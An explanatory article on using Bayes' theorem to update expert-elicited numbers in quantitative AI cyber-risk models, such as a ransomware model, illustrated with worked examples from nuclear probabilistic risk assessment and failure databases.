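# Updating expert estimates in AI risk models with sparse incident and evaluation data

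## Expert numbers in AI risk models and what it means to update them

A quantitative AI risk model estimates how much AI systems will add to a certain kind of harm, such as losses from cyberattacks, over a period such as a year. Its builders split the harm into steps and quantities, called nodes, give each node a number and combine the numbers into a total. Because there are few records of harm done with AI, the builders ask experts for most of the numbers that concern AI. Updating one of these numbers means revising it with Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability theory, when evidence arrives that the experts did not have, such as test results for an AI system, an experiment with human users or a run of real incidents.

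AI risk models derive from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the frequency of accidents by breaking them into events whose probabilities engineers can estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government study of nuclear accidents. Before a reactor runs, engineers can list most of the ways it could fail. They cannot do this for general-purpose AI systems, which work in open-ended settings, so the method cannot be applied to them unchanged. Regulators are nevertheless asking for something similar. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but does not specify what those are.

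### Inside one model

AI-enabled cyberattack is among the most developed areas of AI risk modeling, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on language models as stand-ins for expert panels. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit organization that works on AI risk management, published nine models of such attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage of each type of attack from four factors:

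expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

One of the nine is about ransomware. A criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands money. To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues divide the attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of what attackers do, and assume that the group must succeed at every one. The table gives their baseline, which assumes that attackers get no real help from AI.

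| Node | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Initial access to the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Execution of malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Discovery of valuable systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
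| Lateral movement to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collection of data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Command and control (a working link to the malware) | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encryption of the victim's files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Payment of the ransom | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values suggests that about 6.4% of attempts end with encrypted files and 1.9% with a ransom payment. At those rates, ten groups making 200 attempts each per year would encrypt the files of about 130 companies and collect ransoms from about 40. These figures indicate only the rough scale, because multiplying the most likely values of several skewed distributions does not give the most likely value of the total, or its average. Murray and colleagues therefore work with whole distributions.

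Even the baseline relies on a good deal of judgment. To get ten groups, the team started with an assumed 700 affiliates, the gangs that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those target companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the rest enter through a software flaw. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, getting 150 from the working hours of ten people, 350 from past successes and 400 from the income needed to keep a gang together, and settled on 200. The figure of 350 assumes that about one attempt in ten succeeds technically, so evidence of a lower success rate should raise the estimated number of attempts. The model can't make this adjustment because it has no link between the nodes for success rate and number of attempts.

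### What the experts contribute

Modelers don't even have crime statistics from which to estimate the effect of AI. They need to estimate uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. No verifiable data link an AI system's test scores to the uplift it gives real criminals. Experiments could measure uplift, but Murray and colleagues point out that they are costly and sometimes impossible, since nobody can, for example, recruit a leading state's intelligence service to attack defense contractors with and without AI. Experiments also cover only existing AI systems, whereas the models are meant to estimate future risk. Nuclear engineers facing the same problem have long turned to experts.

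*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts estimate the value of a node in a risk model. The experts assume, for example, that an AI system can solve security problems up to a certain difficulty and that a criminal group has full use of it. Each expert then gives the lowest plausible value for the node, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies within the range. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again, but they don't have to agree.

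The team approached 43 security experts for the cyber models, and nine took part. Each had to make fifty estimates with written reasons, covering ten nodes at five levels of difficulty, and do this twice. The team had the resources to do this only for the small-company ransomware model. For the other eight models, they prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer in the role of five different security specialists. On the ransomware model, which has both sets of answers, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

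Next, the team fits a curve to each expert's answers. For a probability, they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1. For a quantity, they use a PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b and an average of (a + 4m + b)/6. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every node from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

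The shape of a probability distribution can affect expected harm as much as its peak does. In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, but it was lower in the model of espionage by leading states. Murray and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowered the average. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

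Two checks give some evidence of how good the human estimates are. The first is whether experts who are far from the group average give wider ranges, as they presumably should. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of the expert's range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted for being far from the group and others hardly did. The whole group may still be wrong together. In a separate test of the baseline, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities, invented reasons to match, and sent all twelve to a reviewer who knew that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch large errors, such as 90% changed to 25%, but the test used only one reviewer and included no small errors.

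### Prior, likelihood and posterior

In Bayesian statistics, the curve fitted to an expert's answers is called an elicited prior. It is a probability distribution for a node's value, built from the expert's estimates before anyone uses the new data. A credible interval is a range that contains the unknown value with a stated probability, given the prior and any data so far. For example, the baseline range of 20% to 90% for the execution of malicious code is a 90% credible interval.

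When data arrive, the analyst asks of every candidate value how probable the data would be if that value were the true one. The answers, taken together, form the likelihood. Bayes' theorem says that the probability of a candidate value after the data is proportional to its probability before the data, multiplied by its likelihood. With θ for the unknown value and y for the data:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

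Here p(θ) is the prior, p(y | θ) is the likelihood, and p(θ | y) is the posterior, the distribution for the unknown value after combining the prior and likelihood. The denominator p(y) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all candidate values (an integral if the values are continuous). Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose for simplicity that the true value of the execution node is either 50% or 20%, and that an expert gives 50% a 70% chance of being the true value. A security team then stages five realistic attempts, and one succeeds. If the true value is 50%, the chance of exactly one success in five is 5 × 0.5 × 0.5⁴, or 0.156. If it is 20%, the chance is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 0.410.

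| Candidate value | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.410 | 0.123 | 0.53 |

Each entry in the last column is the entry to its left divided by that column's sum, 0.232. The expert's average estimate fell from 41% before the trial (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%) to 34% after it. A single failed attempt would have moved it from 41% to 38%.

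If the team had staged no attempts, it would also have seen no successes, and the estimate would not have changed. A count of events therefore means little without the exposure, the amount of operation in which events could have occurred. The exposure is the number of attempts for the execution node and the number of actor-years for a yearly rate. The ransomware service LockBit, for example, had more than 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates. If the number of affiliates was constant, the exposure was 760 affiliate-years and the rate was about 3.3 victims per affiliate per year. If LockBit had fewer affiliates in its early years, the exposure was smaller and the true rate was higher.

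Bayes' theorem can only shift belief among values to which the prior gave some probability, which matters when choosing a curve. If the true value in the example had been 80%, the analyst could not have reached it with any number of trials. A PERT distribution has a milder form of this problem because it gives no probability to values above its maximum. If an expert's curve for the number of attackers ends too low, no amount of data will move the posterior above that maximum.

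### Which evidence bears on which node

A risk model has different kinds of nodes, and evidence that is informative about one may be nearly useless for another.

| Kind of node | Example | Most direct evidence | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability per attempt | Chance that malicious code runs | Evaluations with repeated trials; incident records that include failures | A test network differs from a real company's; failed attacks seldom become public |
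| Rate per year | Attempts per group | Incidents divided by exposure | The number of groups is itself a guess |
| Size of harm | Cost of one successful attack | Losses in past incidents | A few very large losses can dominate the average |
| Multiplier for uplift | Success rate with AI divided by success rate without it | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without AI | Volunteers are not criminals; each study covers particular AI systems |

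In SaferAI's models, experts estimate the value with AI, and the team then calculates the multiplier by dividing that estimate by the baseline. An uplift study that finds a doubling of success is compatible with a rise from 10% to 20% or from 30% to 60%, so it determines the node's value only if the baseline is sound.

Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, because they are cheap and can be run on any AI system. They consider uplift studies and red-teaming (expert attempts to draw harmful behavior out of an AI system) more comprehensive, but expensive and quickly outdated. They judge incident reports currently too scarce for quantitative work and not necessarily informative about newer AI systems.

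Totals are hard to use because several explanations can fit them equally well. If a year's ransomware losses are half of what a model implied, there may have been half as many groups, half as many attempts, or less damage per attack. AI capabilities and crime also change at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a change in the statistics to any one level of capability.

### Updating in published models

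When a new AI system solves harder benchmark problems, the user of a SaferAI model enters the higher score and the model returns a higher risk. This does not update the experts' estimates, because the experts gave a value for each level of difficulty in advance and the score only selects among those values. If the experts overestimated what a given score means for real attacks, entering more scores will not correct the error.

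The SaferAI papers propose ways to revise the numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how modelers could use Bayesian methods to combine an expert's prior with limited data, such as results from a new evaluation, into a posterior. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before uplift studies and compare them with the results, and they suggest checking the models against security firms' records. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, they write, its numbers would need a review. This is a useful test of the model, but it doesn't determine how far each number should move.

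None of SaferAI's three papers reports revising a model's elicited values with later data. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) proposes building cyber risk models as networks of linked probabilities, and says that such networks will need to reconcile expert assumptions with observations over time. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, still listed validating and updating models as an open question. As of that date, updating appears to be recommended but not yet practiced in AI risk modeling, although there may be less visible exceptions. The mathematics is not much of an obstacle, at least for the probability nodes, because SaferAI chose beta distributions partly so that updating on successes and failures would take only simple addition.

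## Updating one failure rate from a few events

Nuclear engineers do this addition routinely. Their standard reference in the United States is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood et al., 2003), better known as NUREG/CR-6823. The simplest problem it covers is updating a prior for a single rate or probability after seeing a few events, or none. AI risk modelers face the same problem.

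### Rates

Suppose an event happens at an unknown average rate of λ per year, with the same chance at any moment and regardless of earlier events. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability of exactly x events in t years of exposure:

P(x | λ) = (λt)ˣ × e^(−λt) / x!

Once the analyst knows x and t, this expression, read as a function of λ, is the likelihood.

The prior that goes with it is a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over all positive values. It has two parameters: α, a pure number that controls the shape, and β, which has units of years. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ) and its mean is α/β. Leaving out constants, prior times likelihood is

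λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ) × λˣ × e^(−λt) = λ^(α+x−1) × e^(−(β+t)λ)

which is another gamma curve, with α + x in place of α and β + t in place of β. The analyst only has to add the number of events to the first parameter and the exposure to the second. Statisticians call a prior conjugate if its posterior has the same form.

A gamma(α, β) prior has the same effect as an imaginary record of α earlier events in β years. The posterior mean, (α + x)/(β + t), is the total number of events divided by the total number of years, with the imaginary record and the real data combined. It is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, with a weight of β/(β + t) on the prior mean.

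In one of the handbook's examples, a plant had one event of a certain kind in 4.89 reactor-years, an observed rate of 0.20 per year. The table shows the result under three priors.

| Prior | Imaginary past data | Prior mean | Posterior | Posterior mean | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.5 events in 0 years | none | gamma(1.5, 4.89) | 0.31 | 0.036 to 0.80 |
| Industry | 1.53 events in 10.63 years | 0.14 | gamma(2.53, 15.52) | 0.16 | 0.038 to 0.36 |
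| Constrained noninformative | 0.5 events in 3.47 years | 0.14 | gamma(1.5, 8.36) | 0.18 | 0.021 to 0.47 |

The industry prior pools the records of many plants to describe how the failure rate varies between them. It counts as more than twice as many years of data as the plant's own record, so the prior mean gets 68% of the weight and the estimate changes little.

The Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, is meant for an analyst who knows nothing about the rate. Jeffreys found a rule for choosing a prior that gives consistent answers whether the analyst works with the rate or with the average time between events. A flat prior would give different answers, because a curve that is flat for the rate is not flat for the average time. For a Poisson rate, Jeffreys' rule gives a density proportional to 1/√λ, which is a gamma curve with α = 0.5 and β = 0. The area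 under this curve is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution and has no mean, but the posterior is a proper distribution as soon as there is any exposure. Smith notes in *Bayesian Inference using Python*, a 2026 tutorial for risk analysts, that the resulting credible intervals roughly equal the confidence intervals of non-Bayesian statistics.

The Jeffreys estimate of 0.31 is higher than the observed rate of 0.20 because the prior adds half an event and no time. This raises the estimate by half when only one event has been observed, but would hardly change it after fifty.

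The constrained noninformative prior keeps the industry mean but is otherwise as vague as possible. For a rate, it is equivalent to having seen half an event in 1/(2 × mean) years. It suits an analyst who trusts the industry average but doubts that this plant is typical. In the example, the prior mean gets 42% of the weight in the updated estimate.

The highest of the three estimates is about twice the lowest, and the credible intervals overlap almost completely. A single event can't show which prior is best, so the analyst has to choose mainly by judging whether the other plants are similar enough to be informative.

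### Probabilities per attempt

For a node such as the chance that an attack step succeeds, the exposure is a number of attempts, n. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution:

P(x | p) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)^(n−x)

The conjugate prior for p is a beta distribution with parameters a and b and a mean of a/(a + b). Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), so multiplying by the likelihood adds to the exponents. After x successes in n attempts, beta(a, b) becomes beta(a + x, b + n − x). The prior is therefore equivalent to a + b imaginary attempts, of which a were successes and b were failures.

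Kelly and Smith (2009) use emergency diesel generators as an example in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The industry prior for the probability that a generator fails to start is beta(0.957, 190), equivalent to about one failure in 191 demands, with a mean of 0.50%. One plant's generators then failed to start once in 75 demands, a rate of 1.3%. The posterior is beta(1.957, 264), with a mean of 0.74% and a 90% credible interval of 0.13% to 1.8%. The posterior mean is closer to the prior mean than to the plant's rate because the prior represents more than twice as many demands.

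The Jeffreys prior for a probability is beta(0.5, 0.5), which has a mean of 50%. That may be tolerable for an attack step that could easily succeed or fail, but it is a poor starting point for the probability that a generator fails to start. After ten starts without a failure, the estimate would still be 0.5/11, or 4.5%. Smith justifies constrained noninformative priors on the grounds that such a high prior mean can influence the result too much when data are sparse. A beta distribution with a = 0.5 and the desired mean approximates such a prior well. With a prior mean of 0.5%, the same ten starts give an estimate of 0.45%.

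Both update rules work only if the attempts or years are alike. If attackers learn from each failure, or defenders fix the flaw after the first success, the probability changes between attempts and simple addition gives the wrong answer.

### When nothing has happened

A small loss-of-coolant accident is a leak of reactor cooling water through a small break. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) described its rate with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Risk analysts like this distribution for quantities that are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and they usually specify it by its median and its error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. The study's median was 0.001 per reactor-year and its error factor was 10, so the 90% range ran from 0.0001 to 0.01. The mean was 0.0027, well above the median, because the distribution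 has a long upper tail.

The handbook updates this prior with 2,102 reactor-years in which no small loss-of-coolant accident occurred. With zero events, the Poisson likelihood is e^(−2102λ). The lognormal prior is not conjugate, so the analyst has to calculate the posterior numerically. Its mean is 0.00035, or about one accident in 2,900 reactor-years.

A common shortcut replaces the lognormal with a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance, then updates it by addition. This gamma has α = 0.164 and β = 61.6 reactor-years. The updated mean is 0.164/(61.6 + 2,102), or 0.000076, which is about one accident in 13,000 reactor-years.

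| Prior | Prior mean | Prior 5th percentile | Posterior mean | Posterior 5th percentile | Posterior 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.0027 | 0.0001 | 0.00035 | 0.000045 | 0.00098 |
| Gamma with the same mean and variance | 0.0027 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000076 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00041 |

The two priors have the same mean and variance, and the data are the same, but one posterior mean is almost five times the other. The 5th percentiles differ by a factor of more than ten million.

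A record without events rules out high rates but can't distinguish between low ones. If the true rate were 0.01 per reactor-year, the chance of 2,102 reactor-years without an accident would be less than one in a billion. The chance would be 12% at a rate of 0.001, 81% at 0.0001, and 99.8% at 0.000001. Below about 0.0001 the likelihood is almost flat, so the posterior there has almost the same shape as the prior. The posterior probability of very low rates therefore depends on how much probability the prior gave them.

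The lognormal prior puts less than one millionth of its probability on rates below one in a million reactor-years. The gamma prior puts 22% there, which rises to 39% after the update. An analyst who used the shortcut would therefore be 39% sure that such accidents happen less than once in a million reactor-years, even though nobody stated that belief and the data cover only about two thousand reactor-years. This happens because most of the lognormal's variance comes from its long upper tail. A gamma distribution has a thinner upper tail, so to match the lognormal's mean and variance it has to put a lot of probability close to zero.

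For any gamma prior, the posterior mean after zero events is α/(β + t). When the record t is much longer than β, this is close to α/t, so the estimate is almost proportional to α, the parameter that controls the prior's shape near zero. In an exercise by Kelly and Smith, an analyst proposes a gamma(0.1, 100) prior for the same kind of accident. Its mean of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years seems reasonable, but after 2,276 reactor-years without an accident, the posterior mean is 0.000042 per reactor-year and the 5th percentile is about one accident in 40 quadrillion reactor-years.

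There are better ways to choose the gamma. Kasperek, in *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* (2026), a paper from the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland, keeps the lognormal's mean but picks α so that the two curves are as similar as possible over their whole length. For this, Kasperek uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. A simple approximation to the best value is

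α ≈ 2.71 / (ln EF)²

where EF is the error factor. An error factor of 10 gives α = 0.51, almost the same as the constrained noninformative prior. In the loss-of-coolant example the posterior mean becomes 0.00022, and solving for the best α exactly, which gives 0.63, raises it to 0.00027. That is much closer to 0.00035 but still too low, because even the best-fitting gamma puts more probability on very low rates than the lognormal does.

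Kasperek also checked how much the choice matters for a whole plant. The plant had been using numerical integration to update its failure rates with its own experience, as Swiss regulation requires. The new method lowered the average failure rate by 2.5% and raised the estimated frequency of core damage by 3.7%. Individual failure rates changed much more, with one in twenty falling by over 60% and one in twenty rising by over 45%, though this was partly due to a change in how the plant prepared its generic data. The errors largely cancelled out in a model with many components, most of which had unremarkable records. Errors have less chance to cancel in an AI risk model with ten nodes, only one or two of which have any data.

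The gamma prior's thin upper tail can also make estimates too low. If a plant's failure rate is far above the generic mean, a gamma prior holds the estimate down more than a lognormal prior would. Kasperek found these lower estimates in simulated cases, mostly where analysts would already have noticed that the data and the prior disagree.

### From an expert's range to a prior

Experts don't state values of α and β, so the analyst first turns the range they give into percentiles. If an expert is 90% confident that the rate falls in the range, and the remaining 10% is split evenly, the ends of the range are the 5th and 95th percentiles. At 80% confidence, they are the 10th and 90th.

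For a lognormal prior, the rest is arithmetic. With L and U as the 5th and 95th percentiles,

median = √(L × U), error factor = √(U / L), σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. SaferAI's baseline for the number of attacks by a ransomware group per year runs from 75 to 500, with a most likely value of 200. This gives a median of 194, an error factor of 2.6 and a σ of 0.58. If the person who gave the range had been only 80% confident in it, the divisor would be 1.282 instead of 1.645, and the 90% range would widen to about 57 to 650.

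To fit a gamma prior, a computer searches for the α and β that reproduce the two percentiles. Here α is about 3.4 attempts and β about 0.0138 years, so the range carries as much information as watching a group for five days and counting three or four attempts. If investigators then watch one group for 30 days and count ten attempts, the posterior is gamma(13.4, 0.096), and the estimate for this group falls from 246 attempts per year to 140. The average across all groups would move much less, because the observed group may be unusual.

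Finding a beta prior for a probability takes a similar search. The baseline for the execution of malicious code has a 5th percentile of 20%, a most likely value of 50% and a 95th percentile of 90%. A beta distribution has only two parameters, and none fits all three numbers. Beta(2.5, 1.9) reproduces the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles but peaks at 62.5%, while Beta(3, 3) peaks at 50% but has a range of 19% to 81%. Murray and colleagues fit the curve numerically to the best guess and the range together. They treat the best guess as the curve's peak rather than its mean, because studies have found that experts tend to report the peak. The two can differ greatly when the curve is skewed. For example, the lognormal above for the number of attempts peaks at 139 but has a median of 194 and a mean of 229.

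For the execution node, the choice between the two beta curves hardly affects the update. Their means start at 57% and 50%. After one success in five staged attempts, as in the earlier example, the curves become beta(3.5, 5.9) and beta(4, 7), with means of 37% and 36%. *Prior Models For Positive Spaces*, a 2025 guide to choosing priors, describes this as the usual situation and advises analysts to pick any single-peaked curve that puts enough probability between a lower and an upper threshold. It adds that the tails matter in some applications. The loss-of-coolant accident is one of them, because the data make all but the lower tail of the prior implausible. In such cases the analyst should fit the prior to the expert's percentiles, then check what it implies far below the lowest one.

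### Updating without a conjugate prior

An analyst can update SaferAI's beta distributions by addition, but not its PERT distributions.

| Prior | Use in SaferAI's models | New data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta for one expert | Chance that an attack step succeeds | Successes in a number of attempts | Addition |
| PERT for one expert | Attempts per group per year | Events in a period of exposure | Numerical |
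| Mixture of several experts' betas | Combined estimate of a probability | Successes in a number of attempts | Addition for each expert, then new weights |

A PERT distribution is a stretched beta distribution. Multiplying it by a Poisson likelihood does not give another PERT or any other standard distribution. Gamma distributions for yearly rates would avoid this, but SaferAI left them for later versions to keep the first models simple.

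The difficulty with such priors lies in the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which is a sum over all candidate values. For a single node, a computer can evaluate this sum on a fine grid. For several linked nodes, the number of combinations soon becomes too large, and analysts instead draw samples from the posterior with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. One version, the Metropolis algorithm, works as follows:

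1. Start from any plausible value of the unknown quantity.
2. Propose a new value by taking a random step up or down.
3. Divide prior times likelihood at the new value by prior times likelihood at the current one.
4. If the ratio is above 1, move to the new value. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Record the current value and repeat many thousands of times.

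The denominator is the same for both values and cancels out in the third step, so the analyst doesn't need to calculate it. After an initial stretch, which the analyst discards, the recorded values are distributed like the posterior. Kelly and Smith apply this kind of sampling to a standby pump whose failure probability has a lognormal prior with a mean of 0.003 and an error factor of 10. After no failures in 36 demands, 100,000 samples give a posterior mean of 0.0022, the same as direct numerical integration. Smith does such calculations with a few lines of code in PyMC, a free Python library.

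Sampling can also handle an unknown exposure, which is a common problem with attack data. In Smith's example, a valve with the same prior as the pump failed to open once in somewhere between 12 and 40 demands, but the plant didn't record the exact number. The program treats the number of demands as a second unknown, with every value in that range equally likely, and gives a mean failure probability of 0.0092 with a 90% interval of 0.0007 to 0.031.

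Combining several experts' priors adds a step, which is to reweight the experts by how well each prior predicted the data. Kelly and Smith mix three lognormal priors for a failure probability, with medians of 0.03, 0.001 and 0.003 and weights of 60%, 20% and 20%. The data are one failure in 1,200 demands. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of this result under its prior, which is about 0.3% for the first, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%, the first drops from 60% to under 3%, and the others rise to about 58% and 40%.

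Murray and colleagues draw their experts with equal probability, which is reasonable only before there are any data. With a small change to their simulation, an analyst could weight each draw by the likelihood of the new data given the values drawn. This would update the beta and PERT nodes and the experts' weights in a single pass. The method works poorly when most of the draws fit the data very badly, because a handful of draws then carry nearly all the weight. In that case the analyst needs either many more draws or Markov chain Monte Carlo.

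## Failure databases as a source of priors

The industry priors in the examples above, which engineers call generic priors, came from databases of equipment failures. Each prior depends on many decisions about what counts as a failure, which component it belongs to and how often that component had a chance to fail.

### How a breakdown becomes a number

An emergency diesel generator powers a reactor's safety systems when the grid fails. Before analysts can count its failures, they have to define the component's boundary. A jammed breaker between the generator and the plant counts as a generator failure if the boundary includes the breaker, and as a breaker failure otherwise. Analysts also separate failure modes, the ways a component can fail, because each has its own exposure. The table gives figures from *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and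 Kvarfordt, 2021) for 234 generators at US plants from 2006 to 2020.

| Failure mode | Failures | Exposure | Published distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to start | 136 | 61,363 demands | beta(23.8, 10,700) | 0.22% per demand |
| Fails to take up its load and run for the first hour | 172 | 53,343 hours | gamma(3.61, 1,090 hours) | 0.33% per hour |
| Fails to keep running after that | 155 | 137,584 hours | gamma(3.83, 3,250 hours) | 0.12% per hour |

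If a plant needs a generator for 24 hours, these means imply a failure probability of about 3.2%, most of it from the hours after the first. The estimate therefore depends on whether analysts classify failures as early or late, which the reports don't always make clear. Kiper, Trull and Degonish (2020), Westinghouse engineers who reviewed the US data for a group of reactor owners, give an example in *Component Reliability Data Issues for Continued Discussion with NRC*. A generator began to leak oil about ten minutes into a monthly test, and the database recorded a first-hour failure. The likely cause was metal fatigue that had built up over many test runs, so the leak could just as well have appeared late in a long run.

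US nuclear plant operators must report significant events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had collected more than 54,000 such reports since 1980, according to its 2019 training course *Evidence and Estimation*. The reports vary in detail, and analysts often have to judge whether the equipment actually failed. Operators also send failure records, along with some counts of demands and running hours, to a database at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. This reporting is partly compulsory and partly voluntary.

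Staff at Idaho National Laboratory then recode many of the failures for use in risk models, and remove or correct suspicious counts of demands and hours. They load the results into the NRC's Reliability and Availability Data System (RADS), a database with a built-in calculator that estimates failure rates for one plant or for the whole industry. RADS holds equipment data from 1997 onward. The individual records are proprietary, so outsiders see only the industry averages.

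Those averages first appeared in NUREG/CR-6928, a 2007 report by Eide, Wierman and colleagues that mostly used data from 1998 to 2002. The report by Ma and colleagues is its third update. The NRC uses the distributions in its own risk models of US plants and revises them every four or five years. In April 2024, the NRC's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases* listed the next revision for around 2026, with data through 2025.

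Other countries and industries have similar databases. The Swedish T-Book covers reactors in Sweden and Finland, and ZEDB is a central database for German nuclear operators. OREDA, which a group of oil and gas companies began in the early 1980s, covers equipment on offshore platforms. It grades failures by severity. A critical failure stops the equipment from doing its job, a degraded failure impairs it, and an incipient failure is a defect that would get worse without repair. Counting all three grades gives a much higher rate than counting only critical failures, so an OREDA rate is hard to interpret without knowing which grades it includes.

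### From the industry's record to one plant's estimate

The plant in the earlier diesel example had one failure to start in 75 demands. With the older industry prior, beta(0.957, 190), that failure raised the estimate from 0.50% to 0.74%. With the current prior, beta(23.8, 10,700), the posterior is beta(24.8, 10,774), and the estimate rises only from 0.22% to 0.23%.

The current prior is so firm because it carries as much weight as about 10,700 demands, its effective prior sample size. This is less than the 61,363 demands in the record because the prior also allows for differences between plants. The average US generator gets about 17 or 18 demands a year, most of them presumably tests, so a plant with two generators would need about 300 years of its own data to match the weight of the prior.

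The Swiss requirement for such updates comes from a guideline by the nuclear regulator, ENSI. The English version, ENSI's *Probabilistic Safety Analysis (PSA)* (2019), requires plants to combine their own failure data with generic data "through a Bayesian updating process" for each group of components. The October 2024 amendment of the German original, ENSI's *Probabilistische Sicherheitsanalyse (PSA)* (2018), keeps this requirement.

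The guideline also sets rules for the data used in the update. For every failure, the plant has to record the component and its group, the failure mode, the root cause, the date and the state of the plant at the time. It takes the number of demands and running hours from its own documents and checks that its tests represent a real demand. If it has replaced or heavily modified a component, it has to discuss whether the existing data still apply. Before using generic data, it has to compare the design, operating conditions, boundaries and failure modes with those of its own equipment. Plants don't usually keep failure statistics for mass-produced parts such as electronic circuits, and may use the generic figures for these directly.

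Ayoub, Ariu and Nusbaumer built software for these updates at the Leibstadt nuclear plant and describe it in the 2018 paper *Improved Bayesian Update Method for Components Failure Rates*. In one of their examples, the generic prior is gamma(1.75, 565,000 hours), with a mean of 3.1 failures per million hours. The plant recorded ten failures in 1.63 million hours, or 6.1 per million. The posterior mean is 11.75 failures divided by 2.195 million hours, or 5.4 per million. Because the prior is weak, the plant's record gets about three quarters of the weight.

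Leibstadt's plant model divides equipment more finely than the generic databases do, so one generic rate may cover several of its components. Kasperek splits such a rate in a fixed ratio. Suppose the prior above covered a pump together with its motor, and the motor caused 40% of the failures. The motor's prior would then be gamma(0.70, 565,000) and the pump's gamma(1.05, 565,000). If the two rates are independent, their sum has the original prior. Lognormal priors can't be split exactly in this way, which is one reason Kasperek converts them to gamma distributions first.

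The Leibstadt software also warns the user if the posterior mean lies outside the prior's 90% range, since the plant may then differ from those in the database. In a deliberately extreme example by Ayoub and colleagues, nine failures in 4.34 million hours raised the mean from 0.14 to 1.28 failures per million hours, far above the prior's 95th percentile of 0.39. This check works less well with a strong prior. Suppose a plant's two diesel generators failed to start five times in 525 demands, or about 15 years of operation. Under the current US prior, the chance of five or more failures is below 1%. Yet the posterior mean would be only 0.26%, inside the prior's range of 0.15% to 0.30%, and the software would not warn the user until the eleventh failure. It is safer to calculate directly how improbable the plant's record would be if the prior were right.

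### Where the databases fall short

Old data can make equipment look less reliable than it is now. The NRC's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* notes that US plants have generally become more reliable since the 1980s and early 1990s. Earlier updates kept adding new years to a record that began in 1998, but Ma and colleagues used only the latest 15 years. Diesel generators failed to start in 0.22% of demands in the new data set, compared with 0.28% (214 of 75,452) in the previous one, even though the two periods overlap.

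Even a 15-year window lags if the rate is changing. If a failure rate falls by 5% a year, its average over 15 years is 47% higher than its current value. A shorter window would be more up to date but contain fewer failures. All US plants together have only about nine failed diesel starts a year, and many components have far fewer. For parts of the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down, Ma and colleagues still rely on data from the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 2018, Leibstadt's list of generic sources still included the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

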